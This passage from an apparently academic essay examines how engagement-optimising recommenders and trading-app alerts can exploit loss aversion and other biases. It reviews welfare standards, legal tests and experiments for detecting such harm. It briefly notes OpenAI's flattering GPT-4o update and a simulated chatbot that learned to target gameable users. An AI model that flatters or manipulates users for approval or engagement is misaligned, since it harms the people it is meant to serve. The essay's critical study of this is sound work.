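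Finally, a trading firm might use an algorithm to buy shares cheaply from panicking sellers. The firm profits from the sellers' loss aversion, and they may bitterly regret selling. But they are the firm's counterparties, and nobody offered them the algorithm as a service. The algorithm serves the firm, as it is supposed to, though people may object to it on other grounds, such as fairness.

| Case | User worse off? | Gain depends on a bias? | User would reject it? | Meant to serve the user? |
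|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings streak | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Padded repair video | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Informed hobby trader | In money | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Algorithm that buys from panicking sellers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alert app that prompts costly sales through fear of loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the alert app in the last row meets all four conditions, and the facts a critic would have to prove about it are assumed in the table.

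A duty to serve the user can come from a promise, a professional relationship or the law. A financial adviser has a clearer duty of this kind than a free feed funded by advertising. The feed's defenders can say that users knowingly trade their attention for free content. But companies present such feeds as selected for the user, and users cannot inspect or negotiate the weights used to make the selection. That seems enough to create some obligation, though a weaker one than an adviser owes a client.

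### Aligned with the owner, misaligned with the user

StubHub adopted the practice of showing fees late in the purchase because it raised revenue. The design was good for the company but bad for many of its customers, so calling it "aligned" or "misaligned" means little unless we specify whose interests we mean.

Other designs fail the owner as well as users. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, even though users' approval had helped it pass testing. In the two-selves model, a platform that keeps raising the moreishness of its content eventually drives everyone away. Here the owner has its own reason to fix the problem, and better measurement helps, such as a longer test that might show people are leaving.

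When a design serves its owner but fails its users, better measurement can make things worse for users, because it shows the owner more precisely how much it can exploit them before the business suffers. Fixing this requires changing the objective or the owner's incentives, through regulation, competition or a different source of income.

Companies often reply that their interests and their users' interests align in the long run, since users abandon products that harm them. This requires users to notice the harm and trace it to the product. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the farewell line that kept people talking longest did not make them significantly more inclined to stop using the app. Similarly, an investor may blame the market for a poor year when trading costs were responsible.

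### Why intent is not needed

Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system does and the interests it is supposed to serve. It can arise without anyone intending it, just as a chair meant to be comfortable can hurt people's backs. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two agents to play a trust game, one exploitative and one fair, and the agents differed only in their reward.

Manipulation is a separate charge, and some accounts of it do require intent. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle argued that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator thinks right for that person. On this account, the alert app cannot manipulate anyone, because it has no view on how frightened an investor ought to be.

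Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) treats carelessness as central to manipulation. In Klenk's view, a manipulator chooses a method because it works and does not care whether it gives the other person good reasons to act. A system that selects alerts purely by how many people open them fits this description well, if a program can be careless. Carroll et al., in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), found that definitions of manipulation vary in how they treat incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive is easier to establish than an intent because it follows from the reward and from how people respond.

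Although the definition does not require intent, its other conditions exclude most cases like that of a bakery whose smell draws in people on a diet without any intent to harm them. Many of those customers would be happy to have bought the bread, and the bakery does not undertake to manage their diets.

Intent and knowledge still matter for blame. If an app's algorithm settled on frightening alerts last week and no employee has looked at them, the company has been negligent at most. If its staff saw the pattern, understood that customers were losing money and kept the alerts because trading was up, the company has chosen to let the harm continue.

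### Worse off by what standard?

Every claim of exploitation relies on a standard of welfare, and different standards lead to different conclusions even about small events. Suppose an alert leads the investor to sell £2,000 of shares, paying a £5 fee. A week later she regrets the sale and buys the shares back at the same price, paying another £5.

| Standard | Did the alert leave her worse off? | Main weakness |
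|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | No, because she chose both trades | Cannot register harm that works through people's choices |
| Informed or reflective choice | Yes, if she would have declined to trade knowing the costs and how the app picked the alert | Nobody can observe this choice directly |
| Measured outcomes | Yes, by £10 | Leaves out whatever nobody measured, such as a week of relief |
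| Bernheim and Rangel | No verdict, unless there is a reason to discount one of her choices | Often silent when choices conflict |

Under revealed preference, whatever a person does under the influence of a design counts as what she prefers, so exploitation through a bias is impossible by definition. Courts sometimes use similar language. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. He described such a feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", according to *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026). The ruling concerned free speech, but as an account of welfare, the comparison would be accurate only if clicks reveal what people want.

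Informed choice corrects for ignorance, and reflective choice also corrects for haste. Their main attraction is that both rely on the user's own values. But researchers have to reconstruct a choice the user never made, and different ways of prompting reflection may produce different answers.

Measured outcomes such as returns, debt or hours of sleep are easier to check. They suit trading apps because most people invest to have more money later. But someone has to choose the outcome, and a regulator who counts only returns will classify an informed hobby trader as a victim. Using several outcomes helps until they conflict, and then someone has to decide how to weigh them, such as how much money an hour of sleep is worth.

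### Bernheim and Rangel's approach

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare from choices even when the choices are inconsistent. Their paper *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) separates the options on a menu, X, from the circumstances of the choice, d. These circumstances include the order of the options, the wording or the time of day. They may affect what a person picks, but an outside judge would not treat them as changing what the options are worth. Let C(X, d) be what the person chooses from menu X in circumstances d. Option x is unambiguously better than option y if

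y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in which both x and y are available

In words, the person never chooses y when x is on offer, whatever the circumstances.

Suppose the investor can hold her shares, sell half or sell everything. She holds without an alert and sells half with one, but never sells everything. The method then ranks both holding and selling half as unambiguously better than selling everything, but does not rank them against each other. These rankings are based only on her choices and require no theory of what she secretly wants.

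The method is awkward to apply to a system that searches for new ways to influence people because, under the unrestricted rule, any design that changes a user's choice also removes the evidence that the choice was bad for her. Suppose the app discovers an alert so alarming that she sells everything. That choice joins the record, so selling everything is no longer unambiguously worse than holding.

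Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to set some choices aside, for example when there is independent evidence that a person misunderstood the options. StubHub's practice of showing fees late partly fits this exception. Visitors who picked a seat before seeing the fee were comparing the wrong prices, which is a reason to give more weight to choices people made when they could see the full price. But these visitors did see the full price before paying, so a defender could say that they knowingly accepted it.

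Alerts are even harder to judge, because a message such as "Down 1.8% today" is accurate and an investor who reads it has not obviously misunderstood anything. If she then sells, discounting her decision would require evidence of a mistake, such as an interview showing that she took the message as a forecast. Losing money is not enough evidence, because well-informed decisions can lose money too.

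### The objection that no true preference exists

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenge the idea that researchers can recover what a person really wants by correcting for errors. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they argue that much of behavioural economics treats each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. They find little psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

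Their argument uses a familiar example in which a cafeteria customer takes either cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front of the display. Even if he knew all the facts about both foods, paid full attention and reasoned perfectly, he might still feel more like eating whichever caught his eye. He would have made no error of reasoning, so correcting errors would not reveal which food he truly prefers.

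The same could be true of the investor. She wants to sell when the app reports that her share is down 1.8% today, and to keep it when the app reports that it is up 10% since she bought it. Both messages are accurate. If she has no settled preference beneath these reactions, neither alert can have led her away from one.

One reply is that many cases don't depend on such fine distinctions. In the Bayreuth experiment, one provider left each investor with more money however the market moved, so anyone who wants more money would prefer that provider.

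People can also have firm views about a method of influence without a firm preference about the result. The investor may not know whether she should sell, and still object to an app that words each message in whichever way makes her most likely to act. She can object without a hidden preference about selling, but she must hold a stable view about the method, and Sugden and colleagues could ask whether that view would also change with how the question is worded.

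Sugden's alternative, in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), is to judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they turn out to want. Prize draws and endless feeds are easier to defend by this standard than by one based on reflection, because both add something that people can take or leave. The standard offers less support for hiding fees or making notifications hard to switch off, because people can hardly use opportunities they cannot find.

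The objection is strongest against claims about taste. If a user watches gossip in one layout and science in another, and regrets neither, there may be no fact about which layout served her better. The objection is weakest when someone pays more for the same thing. A claim of exploitation is therefore safest when several standards support it, for example when a design costs users money, users say they dislike it once they understand it, and they avoid it when they can see the full terms.

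### Is loss aversion a mistake?

Loss aversion may be an ordinary preference. Losing money is unpleasant, and avoiding unpleasant experiences is not irrational. A loss can also have larger consequences than an equal gain. Someone who has committed most of her income to rent may have to move after losing £500, but gaining £500 would barely change her life. An app that shielded her from risk would be doing what she wanted.

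Even so, people who give losses extra weight can be inconsistent in ways they would probably want to correct. Paul Samuelson described in 1963 a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Loss aversion can produce this pattern. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, and each dollar otherwise counts the same, a single bet has a value of

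0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −12.5

Two bets taken together have a one-in-four chance of winning $400, a one-in-two chance of winning $100 and a one-in-four chance of losing $200. Their value is

0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 2.25 × 200 = 37.5

The same person, with the same dislike of losses, turns down each bet when it is offered alone but accepts the two together. The dislike may be a real preference, but the habit of judging each bet separately is harder to defend, because how the bets are grouped makes no difference to the person's life. An app has little influence over how much an investor minds losing money, but its alerts and the period its charts cover greatly influence how often she adds up her gains and losses.

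People may dislike losses partly because they overestimate how bad losing will feel. In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006), Deborah Kermer and three colleagues found that people expected losing a gamble to affect them more than winning it, but the loss affected them less than they had predicted. The experiments used small sums, so they are weak evidence about losing a pension. Still, they suggest that an investor who sells to escape future distress may overestimate it.

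An alert app therefore exploits loss aversion in the relevant sense only if it prompts an investor to make sales that she would not make when looking at her savings as a whole. If she would still want to sell after seeing the longer record of those savings, the app has informed her.

### Is home bias a mistake?

Investors may favour domestic companies because they know more about them. In *Local Does as Local Is* (2005), Zoran Ivković and Scott Weisbenner found that American households earned 3.2% a year more on shares in nearby companies than on their other shares. That is close to the 3.1-percentage-point advantage that would justify keeping 90% of a portfolio at home in the earlier two-market example. However, the study compared nearby American companies with distant ones, not domestic shares with foreign ones.

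Mark Seasholes and Ning Zhu reached the opposite conclusion in *Individual Investors and Local Bias* (2010). Using a different method, they found that people's local holdings earned no abnormal return, and that the local shares people bought did worse than the ones they sold. If they are right, many investors mistake familiarity for knowledge.

A second defence is that domestic shares may hedge an investor's other income, doing well when it does badly. Marianne Baxter and Urban Jermann argued the reverse in *The International Diversification Puzzle Is Worse Than You Think* (1997). They estimated that wages and domestic profits tend to rise and fall together, so workers should hold fewer domestic shares than a simple diversification rule suggests. Jonathan Heathcote and Fabrizio Perri responded with *The International Diversification Puzzle Is Not as Bad as You Think* (2013), presenting a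 model in which domestic shares do offset changes in labour income and a strong home tilt is sensible.

This dispute concerns what is best for an average investor, but the best mix for each person depends on her job, her house and the currency she will spend in retirement. A recommender that learns from clicks has no access to these facts. The feedback loop that turned an even mix of funds into a mostly domestic one would do the same for a nurse with good reasons to hedge and for a banker whose salary and shares would collapse together. So even if some home bias is reasonable, the amount the system encourages is unrelated to the amount that is reasonable.

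Misaligned optimisation is even harder to show here than with trading, because the gain in engagement and the cost to the investor may both be small.

### Is frequent trading a mistake?

Evidence from surveys and lotteries suggests that some people trade for fun. For *Trading as Entertainment?* (2009), Daniel Dorn and Paul Sengmueller surveyed more than 1,000 customers of a German discount broker and matched the answers to the customers' accounts. Those who said they enjoyed investing or gambling turned over their portfolios at about twice the rate of the others. In *Do Individual Investors Treat Trading as a Fun and Exciting Gambling Activity?* (2015), Xiaohui Gao and Tse-Chun Lin reported that trading in the shares individual investors favoured fell by between 5% and 9% when Taiwan's lottery had an unusually large jackpot. People seem to treat trading and lotteries partly as substitutes.

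Enjoyment reduces the loss from trading but may not cancel it. If the investor who pays an extra £300 a year in fees values the fun at £100, the prompts leave her £200 worse off.

The defence also fails for people who don't know what their hobby costs, and many investors don't seem to know even how their own investments have done. In *Why Inexperienced Investors Do Not Learn* (2007), Markus Glaser and Martin Weber asked customers of an online broker to estimate their own past returns, and found no detectable correlation between the estimates and the real figures.

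An app could distinguish customers who trade as a hobby from those who are mistaken about their results by showing each customer a running total of their costs and their return compared with not trading. Customers who then traded as much as before could credibly say they were choosing entertainment. A company that declined to show the total because trading might fall would be admitting that some of its engagement depends on customers not knowing these figures.

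### What the law requires

Regulators and courts do not use the phrase "misaligned optimisation", but several of their tests overlap with the four conditions.

The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires financial firms to act in good faith towards retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. One example of bad faith in the rules is exploiting behavioural biases to mislead customers or create demand. The FCA must show that a firm's conduct fell short, but a firm can breach the obligation to avoid foreseeable harm without intending to exploit anyone. The FCA also says that trading apps must design and test their services so that customers can make properly informed decisions. After its experiment, it said it would keep the apps under review, and it has since published findings from a review.

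Article 5 of the EU's AI Act sets a higher bar. An authority must show that an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It must also show that these techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, change what they decide, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, and the ban can apply to a system that learned such techniques in training without anyone intending it. A companion chatbot designed to be more engaging falls outside the ban if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. A separate clause protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban has applied since February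 2025 (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*), but the guidelines are not binding.

The European Commission's case against Meta rests on another law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission has to show that Meta failed to do this, not that it exploited a particular bias or harmed a particular person. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), published on 10 July, faults Meta's assessment of features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and finds that users could easily dismiss the time-management tools. The Commission wants a recommender that is "less engagement-oriented". The findings are preliminary, and Meta disputes them. If the final decision goes against Meta, it could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

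The Los Angeles case concerned harm to one person, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. On the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors had to decide whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, and whether Meta failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. On 25 March they answered yes to each question, and they also found YouTube negligent. None of the questions on Meta's form mentioned a cognitive bias. The Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* reports that the jury also found malice and split 10–2 on negligence.

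The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules* reported that a federal appeals court allowed thousands of similar lawsuits to go ahead in August.

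## Detecting exploitation by experiment

The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether a design had harmed one woman, but an experiment can show whether a design harms its users in general and whether it does so through a bias. To show this, researchers need evidence that a change to the system raises engagement and lowers some measure of benefit to users, and that both effects are larger in people more prone to the bias.

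Suppose the makers of the alert app want to compare alarming alerts with plain ones. They first measure each investor's loss aversion, since the alerts themselves might change it. Then they assign investors at random to one wording or the other and record two outcomes. Let T be 1 for alarming alerts and 0 for plain ones, and let B be the strength of an investor's bias. The analysis fits two equations:

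engagement = a + bT + cB + kTB + error

benefit = a′ + b′T + c′B + k′TB + error

Here b and b′ are the effects of alarming alerts on someone with no bias. The interaction terms, k and k′, are the additional effects for each unit of bias. If the alerts exploit loss aversion, k should be positive and k′ negative, and the total effect on benefit, b′ + k′B, should be negative for people with the bias.

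These invented numbers show what such a result might look like:

| Investors | Alerts opened per week, plain | Alerts opened per week, alarming | Yearly gain after costs, plain | Yearly gain after costs, alarming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less loss-averse half (B = 0) | 4.0 | 4.2 | £540 | £535 |
| More loss-averse half (B = 1) | 4.0 | 5.5 | £540 | £460 |

In this case b is 0.2, k is 1.3, b′ is −£5 and k′ is −£75. A team that looked only at average openings would see a rise of 21%. If yearly gains had instead fallen by £40 in both halves, the alerts would have been harmful, but not because of loss aversion. If the more loss-averse half had opened more alerts and lost nothing, the alerts might just have given them information they wanted.

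This test randomises the wording but not the bias, so differences in wealth or experience could produce the same pattern. With two groups of equal size, detecting an interaction also takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. The FCA's trading-app experiment used much of this design, but it compared people by financial literacy, which is not a bias, and participants' returns were too noisy to show a small loss.

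### Asking people what they want to see

A company can measure benefit by asking users what they want and comparing their answers with what its ranking shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this for Twitter as outside researchers in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter had already found in its own A/B tests that ranking posts by predicted engagement made people spend more time on the site than showing posts in chronological order.

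In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each had come from, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the personalised feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations:

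| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose. But among political tweets, the ranking favoured angry ones, and users wanted the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed. Users' choices of whom to follow cannot easily explain this, because the chronological feed reflected the same choices. The study did not measure how strongly each user was drawn to angry content, so it has no interaction term and can't show that the users most drawn to it were the worst served.

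Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about twenty tweets for each user by that user's own survey answers and kept the top ten. This stated-preference feed contained less anger and less partisan content, but almost all of the drop in partisan content came from removing tweets from the other political side. The feed also removed hostility towards the reader's own side but left hostility towards the other side about as common. On Facebook, by contrast, Agan and colleagues had found that people said they wanted to see friends of other races and religions about as much as friends of their own. People's preference for their own political side may therefore be partly deliberate, and ranking by survey answers can reproduce confirmation bias. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed contained much less hostility without showing users more from their own side.

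The re-ranking used only about twenty tweets, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they may have grown tired of answering the same questions. They also rated tweets at only one point in time, so the results don't show how either feed affects people over months.

Platforms cannot survey every user about every post, so several train a model to predict the answers, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop of industry and academic experts. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Such predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in users' answers, so engagement predictions can easily dominate the ranking even after a company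 adds predicted survey answers to the ranking formula.

### Paying people to use less

Another approach is to change the user's situation rather than the system. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app on their phones that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The experiment tested for habit formation, in which using something today increases the desire for it tomorrow, and for self-control problems, in which people use more today than they would have chosen in advance. Economists define addiction as the combination of the two.

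To test for habit formation, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another random group set daily time limits that took effect the next day and that most users could not immediately override. Participants were not paid to use the limits, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants were also willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks, which someone without a self-control problem would have no reason to do.

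Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of habit and self-control to these results. They estimated that, without self-control problems, participants would use the apps for 48 fewer minutes a day on average, a 31% reduction. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary, reports that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

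This experiment comes closer than the Twitter study to the full two-outcome test. Both treatments cut use and reduced self-reported signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than intended. They also had more positive effects on people who had scored higher on addiction at the start, which is the kind of interaction the test is meant to detect. The payments raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Measures of happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

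But neither treatment altered the apps, so the 31% is the share of use that depends on self-control problems, whatever their source. It doesn't measure how much of that share comes from ranking, autoplay or notifications. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread across the major apps. Participants volunteered, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal use. Limits hidden in a settings menu would probably have had a smaller effect.

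Researchers could test whether a design feature exploits poor self-control by randomising both the feature and access to usage limits in the same experiment. Suppose autoplay adds 20 minutes of use a day for people without limits and five for people with them. The 15-minute difference would suggest that much of autoplay's effect relies on poor self-control. Differences in age or wealth could not explain the gap, because the researchers assigned access to limits at random.

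A limit would also cap extra viewing that people valued, so the experiment should let them revise their limits after they have tried the feature. Allcott and colleagues distinguish engaging features, which make people want to allow themselves more time in future, from addictive ones, which make people want to restrict their time. They consider telling the two apart a key challenge for policy and call for more research.

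### Comparing with people who know better

The group with limits also stands in for people without the bias, so everyone else's choices can be judged against its choices. Researchers can study ignorance in the same way, by comparing most people with those who are well informed. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bart Bronnenberg and three colleagues, 2015) reported that pharmacists chose national brands of headache remedy over cheaper store brands 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average shopper. The gap suggests that many shoppers pay extra because they don't know the products are equivalent.

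Experts may differ from other people in more than knowledge. A professional investor who ignores an app's alerts may also have more money, less free time and another source of news. Giving the information to randomly chosen people avoids this problem, and StubHub's test did this in effect by showing half of its visitors the full price from the start. Comparing informed and uninformed people is less useful when information doesn't remove the bias, since an investor can know exactly how often shares fall and still sell in a panic.

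### Keeping a group back for years

Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Many also keep a holdout, a random group of users who do not get the new features, and compare it with everyone else over six to twelve months or longer. Holdouts can reveal effects that reverse after the launch test ends.

Two of these examples come from the workshop paper. The other comes from *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post quoting the company's analysts:

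| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed many quality measures, including penalties for clickbait, from some users' ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and was rising by three months |
| Facebook sent some users fewer notifications | Use fell | Use higher after a year |

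In each case a short test would have favoured the design that later lost engagement. One plausible reason is that people react to clickbait at once but take months to tire of it. All three results concern activity, however, so they reveal designs that eventually hurt the company. The same measures would miss a design that keeps people coming back for years while making them worse off.

A holdout can detect that kind of harm only if it also measures benefit. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used a holdout, begun in 2013, in which a random 0.5% of Facebook users see no advertisements in their feed. In 2022 the researchers offered users in 13 countries a random sum between $5 and $100 to deactivate their account for a month. The company honoured a small random sample of the accepted offers, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The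 researchers used the 53,083 answers to estimate the sum at which half of each group would accept.

Users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than users who did not, but the two groups' valuations of it, $31.04 and $31.95 a month, did not differ significantly. Anyone who used time spent to measure benefit would have concluded that ads made Facebook noticeably worse for its users. The experiment tested ads rather than a cognitive bias, but it shows that engagement on a working platform can differ between groups without a significant difference in how much users value the platform.

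Those valuations have weaknesses too. Someone with a strong habit may demand more money to give up an app without benefiting more from it. Few users who saw the invitation completed the survey (2.4% of those with ads and 3.1% of those without), although the researchers weighted the answers to correct for such differences. People who had already left Facebook could not answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign that ads had driven users away, since the median user in both groups had belonged for more than 11 years. But in a holdout test of a more worrying design, the people it harmed might leave before they could be surveyed.

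### Inferring benefit from return visits

A company might avoid surveys by looking at when people come back. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and other researchers at Meta (2024) extend the two-selves model to include return times. They assume that a moreish session creates a strong urge to return that fades fast, whereas a useful session creates a weaker urge that lasts longer.

In their model, every past visit raises the rate at which the user returns. If s is the time since a past visit, the rate at time t is

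λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

where the sum runs over all past visits and μ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway. The first term in the brackets is the pull of impulse and the second is the pull of utility. α₁ and α₂ are the average numbers of extra visits each pull directly triggers, and they depend on what the user saw. β₁ and β₂ determine how fast the pulls fade, with β₁ larger than β₂.

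Suppose that β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, as in the paper's simulations, and that time runs in days. A session of gossip has an α₁ of 0.4 and an α₂ of 0.1, and a session of science videos has the reverse. Each triggers half an extra visit in total, but at different times:

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day, gossip | Extra visits per day, science |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after | 1.70 | 0.80 |
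| 12 hours | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In the original two-selves model, no amount of data on session length could separate moreishness from span. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, swapping the two pulls changes when the user visits. They prove that unlimited data on visits would identify both pulls if the pulls fade at different rates, the user sees sufficiently varied content, and what the system shows does not depend on when the user visited before. Many real recommenders would break the last condition because they choose items using the user's recent activity.

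The researchers tested the method only on simulated data. Ranking items by estimated utility achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation, while ranking by impulse and utility combined achieved little more than half of that when the two conflicted. The estimates got worse as the pulls of impulse and utility faded at more similar rates, and when the rates were equal the method could not separate the two. The method also needed a lot of data, with one experiment using about a million visits by a single simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits. A platform could pool the records of similar users, but it would first have to identify them.

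Habit is a more basic problem because the model counts any lasting pull as utility, and Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction. In the phone experiment, three weeks of reduced use still affected people six weeks later, so habits can last as long as the pull that the model counts as utility. A platform that relied on return visits alone might give its highest utility scores to the content that formed the strongest habits.

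### A recommender with a brake

A company that has detected exploitation needs an alternative design to test. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving one recommender two parts with opposing rewards. One part earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one when a session runs long. Both parts are bandit algorithms that adapt as the user's preferences change.

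Livella's team tested the idea on simulated users who chose partly by habit and partly by planning. Long sessions could have harmful after-effects, while short ones did little or no damage. For each type of user, the team ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps and compared the pair with a recommender whose two parts both sought engagement.

Under the engagement-seeking version, users for whom most content was addictive usually became addicted, by the simulation's definition, and users for whom most content was harmless gradually left the platform. Adding the brake reduced addiction, but many users then stopped using the platform entirely, so a company would have little reason to adopt it. The results improved when the engagement part learned more slowly. They improved further when both parts learned from every interaction, which made a balanced mix of social media and healthy activities more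 stable.

The researchers could set how much each simulated user relied on habit while keeping everything else the same, which is an advantage over experiments with people. But they also decided which states were healthy and how sessions led to harm. Livella and colleagues acknowledge that the data were synthetic and the users simplified, and no person has yet used the system in their study. A field trial would need to record time spent and a separate measure of benefit, and compare people who had shown more difficulty stopping before the trial with those who had shown less.

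### When only a few people are harmed

Most experiments report averages, which can hide serious harm to a small group. Cunningham and colleagues say that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to measure. The changes may do little harm, or the harm may fall on too few people to move the average.

The number of people an experiment needs follows from a rule that Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times as large as its standard error. If each arm has n users and d is the effect in standard deviations, the standard error is √(2/n). Setting d equal to 2.8√(2/n) gives

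n ≈ 16/d²

Suppose a design harms 2% of users by one standard deviation, which would be a large loss of wellbeing, and does nothing to the rest. The average effect is 0.02, so detecting it takes about 40,000 users per arm. Among the affected users alone, the effect is 1 and about 16 per arm would be enough. The more accurately researchers can pick out susceptible users beforehand, the smaller the experiment can be:

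| Share of the tested group who are susceptible | Average effect in the group | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (all users) | 0.02 | 40,000 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 400 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 64 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 16 |

This is a practical reason to measure the bias before the experiment starts. Searching for a harmed group afterwards is much less reliable, because a few of the dozens of subgroups will appear harmed by chance alone. The 2% figure matches the share of gameable users that was enough for a simulated chatbot to learn to target them.

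A large platform can easily put 40,000 people in each arm, but getting that many to answer a survey is harder. At a response rate of 2.4%, about 1.7 million people per arm would have to see the invitation. Even a huge sample may not reveal harm to 2% of users if the design slightly pleases the other 98%. If those 98% gained 0.02 standard deviations each, the average effect would be −0.0004, and detecting it would take 100 million users per arm.

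Academic experiments are far smaller. In the phone experiment, the limits raised wellbeing by an estimated 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Detecting an effect that small would take about 10,000 people per arm by this formula, or somewhat fewer after adjusting for people's earlier answers, but the whole experiment had only about 2,000. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether limits improve wellbeing.

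Outsiders also rarely control the system they want to test. Milli's team could record what Twitter showed people but not change it, and Allcott's team could pay people to use Facebook less but not turn off its ranking. The study of Facebook ads was possible because Meta had kept a holdout for nine years, and five of its seven authors worked for the company during the research. Allcott and colleagues want platforms to share data with independent researchers, voluntarily or by law, but data alone would not let those researchers assign users to a different feed.

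## Detecting exploitation from behavioural records and system audits

Outsiders who can't assign a platform's users to a different feed can still study records of what people did, or open their own accounts and watch how the system responds. A recent theorem shows how little researchers can learn from a record of choices alone, even an endless one.

### Two users with the same log

Biechy and colleagues, who also proved the result about confirmation traps, consider a user who repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the outcomes. A static bias distorts those outcomes in the same way every time, whatever the user currently believes. A success registers as a success with probability u, and a failure registers as a success with probability v. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, the user experiences success at the rate

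ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose an investor follows tips from two newsletters. Tips from the first make money 50% of the time, and tips from the second 30%. She registers every success correctly, so u is 1, but she perceives a fifth of the failures as successes, so v is 0.2. She therefore perceives success rates of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 for the first newsletter and 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44 for the second. A second, unbiased investor follows two newsletters whose tips actually make money 60% and 44% of the time.

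If the two investors start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, nobody can tell which is which from their choices. Both are equally likely to pick any given newsletter first. Whichever one they pick, they are equally likely to register a success, so their updated beliefs follow the same probabilities, and so does their next choice. The same is true in every later round. Any test based on choices alone is therefore no better than guessing. If it wrongly labels 10% of unbiased users as biased, it will also miss 90% of the biased ones.

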